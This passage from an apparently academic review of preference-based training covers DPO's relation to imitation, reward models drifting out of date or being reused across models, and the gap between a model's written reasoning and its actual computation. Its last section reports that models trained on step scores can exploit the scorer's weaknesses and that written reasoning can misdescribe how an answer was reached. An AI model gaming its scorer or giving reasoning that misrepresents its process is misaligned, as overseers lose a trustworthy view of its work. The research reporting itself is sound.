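where *π*<sub>w</sub> and *π*<sub>l</sub> are the distributions of preferred and rejected answers. If *β* is 1 and the rejected answers come from the model as it was before training, *π*<sub>l</sub> equals *π*<sub>ref</sub> and the two cancel. The model then simply reproduces the preferred answers. In this special case, judging answers has the same result as writing answers to imitate, so the two approaches are less different than they look.

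In all four comparisons of answer sources, a reward or preference model, not people, judged which answers were better, so the comparisons have the usual weakness of simulated feedback.

### Feedback that goes out of date

Preferences can become outdated even if developers never switch models. A reward model learns from answers written before the language model's training. As training changes the answers, the reward model scores text that is less and less like what it learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that this mismatch can keep training from reaching the best model even with unlimited data.

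Reusing a finished reward model with another language model is also risky. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from one language model. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with how well they chose. But when the researchers used 17 reward models to train that language model, some with high scores didn't improve it, especially those built from a different starting model.

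Reward models also slightly favoured answers from the model they were built on. *RewardBench 2* recommends copying a good reward model's recipe rather than using the finished model.

### Written reasoning is not an attribution

The comparison with explanatory interactive learning fails because people there correct attributions, which can mislead but are at least meant to measure what influenced the prediction. A language model's written reasoning is part of its output, and it may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

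The clearest example is the models of Ross, Peters and Marasović, which generated the label before the explanation, so the explanation can't have caused the label. Correcting such an explanation would only have corrected a text about the decision.

Reasoning written before the answer can influence it because the steps become part of the model's input. But the input also includes the original question, so the model doesn't have to rely on the steps. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues note that models regularly reach correct answers through faulty steps. Training pressure on written reasoning can change that reasoning without changing the model's behavior, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step scores can exploit the scorer's weaknesses without reasoning any better.

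Step-level feedback is still useful when the reasoning has to be right, as in a proof or a worked solution for a student. A reader can check each step without knowing anything about the network. But correct-looking steps are weak evidence that a model isn't using a shortcut, so developers who want to stop it from using one still need to test it with the shortcut removed or reversed.
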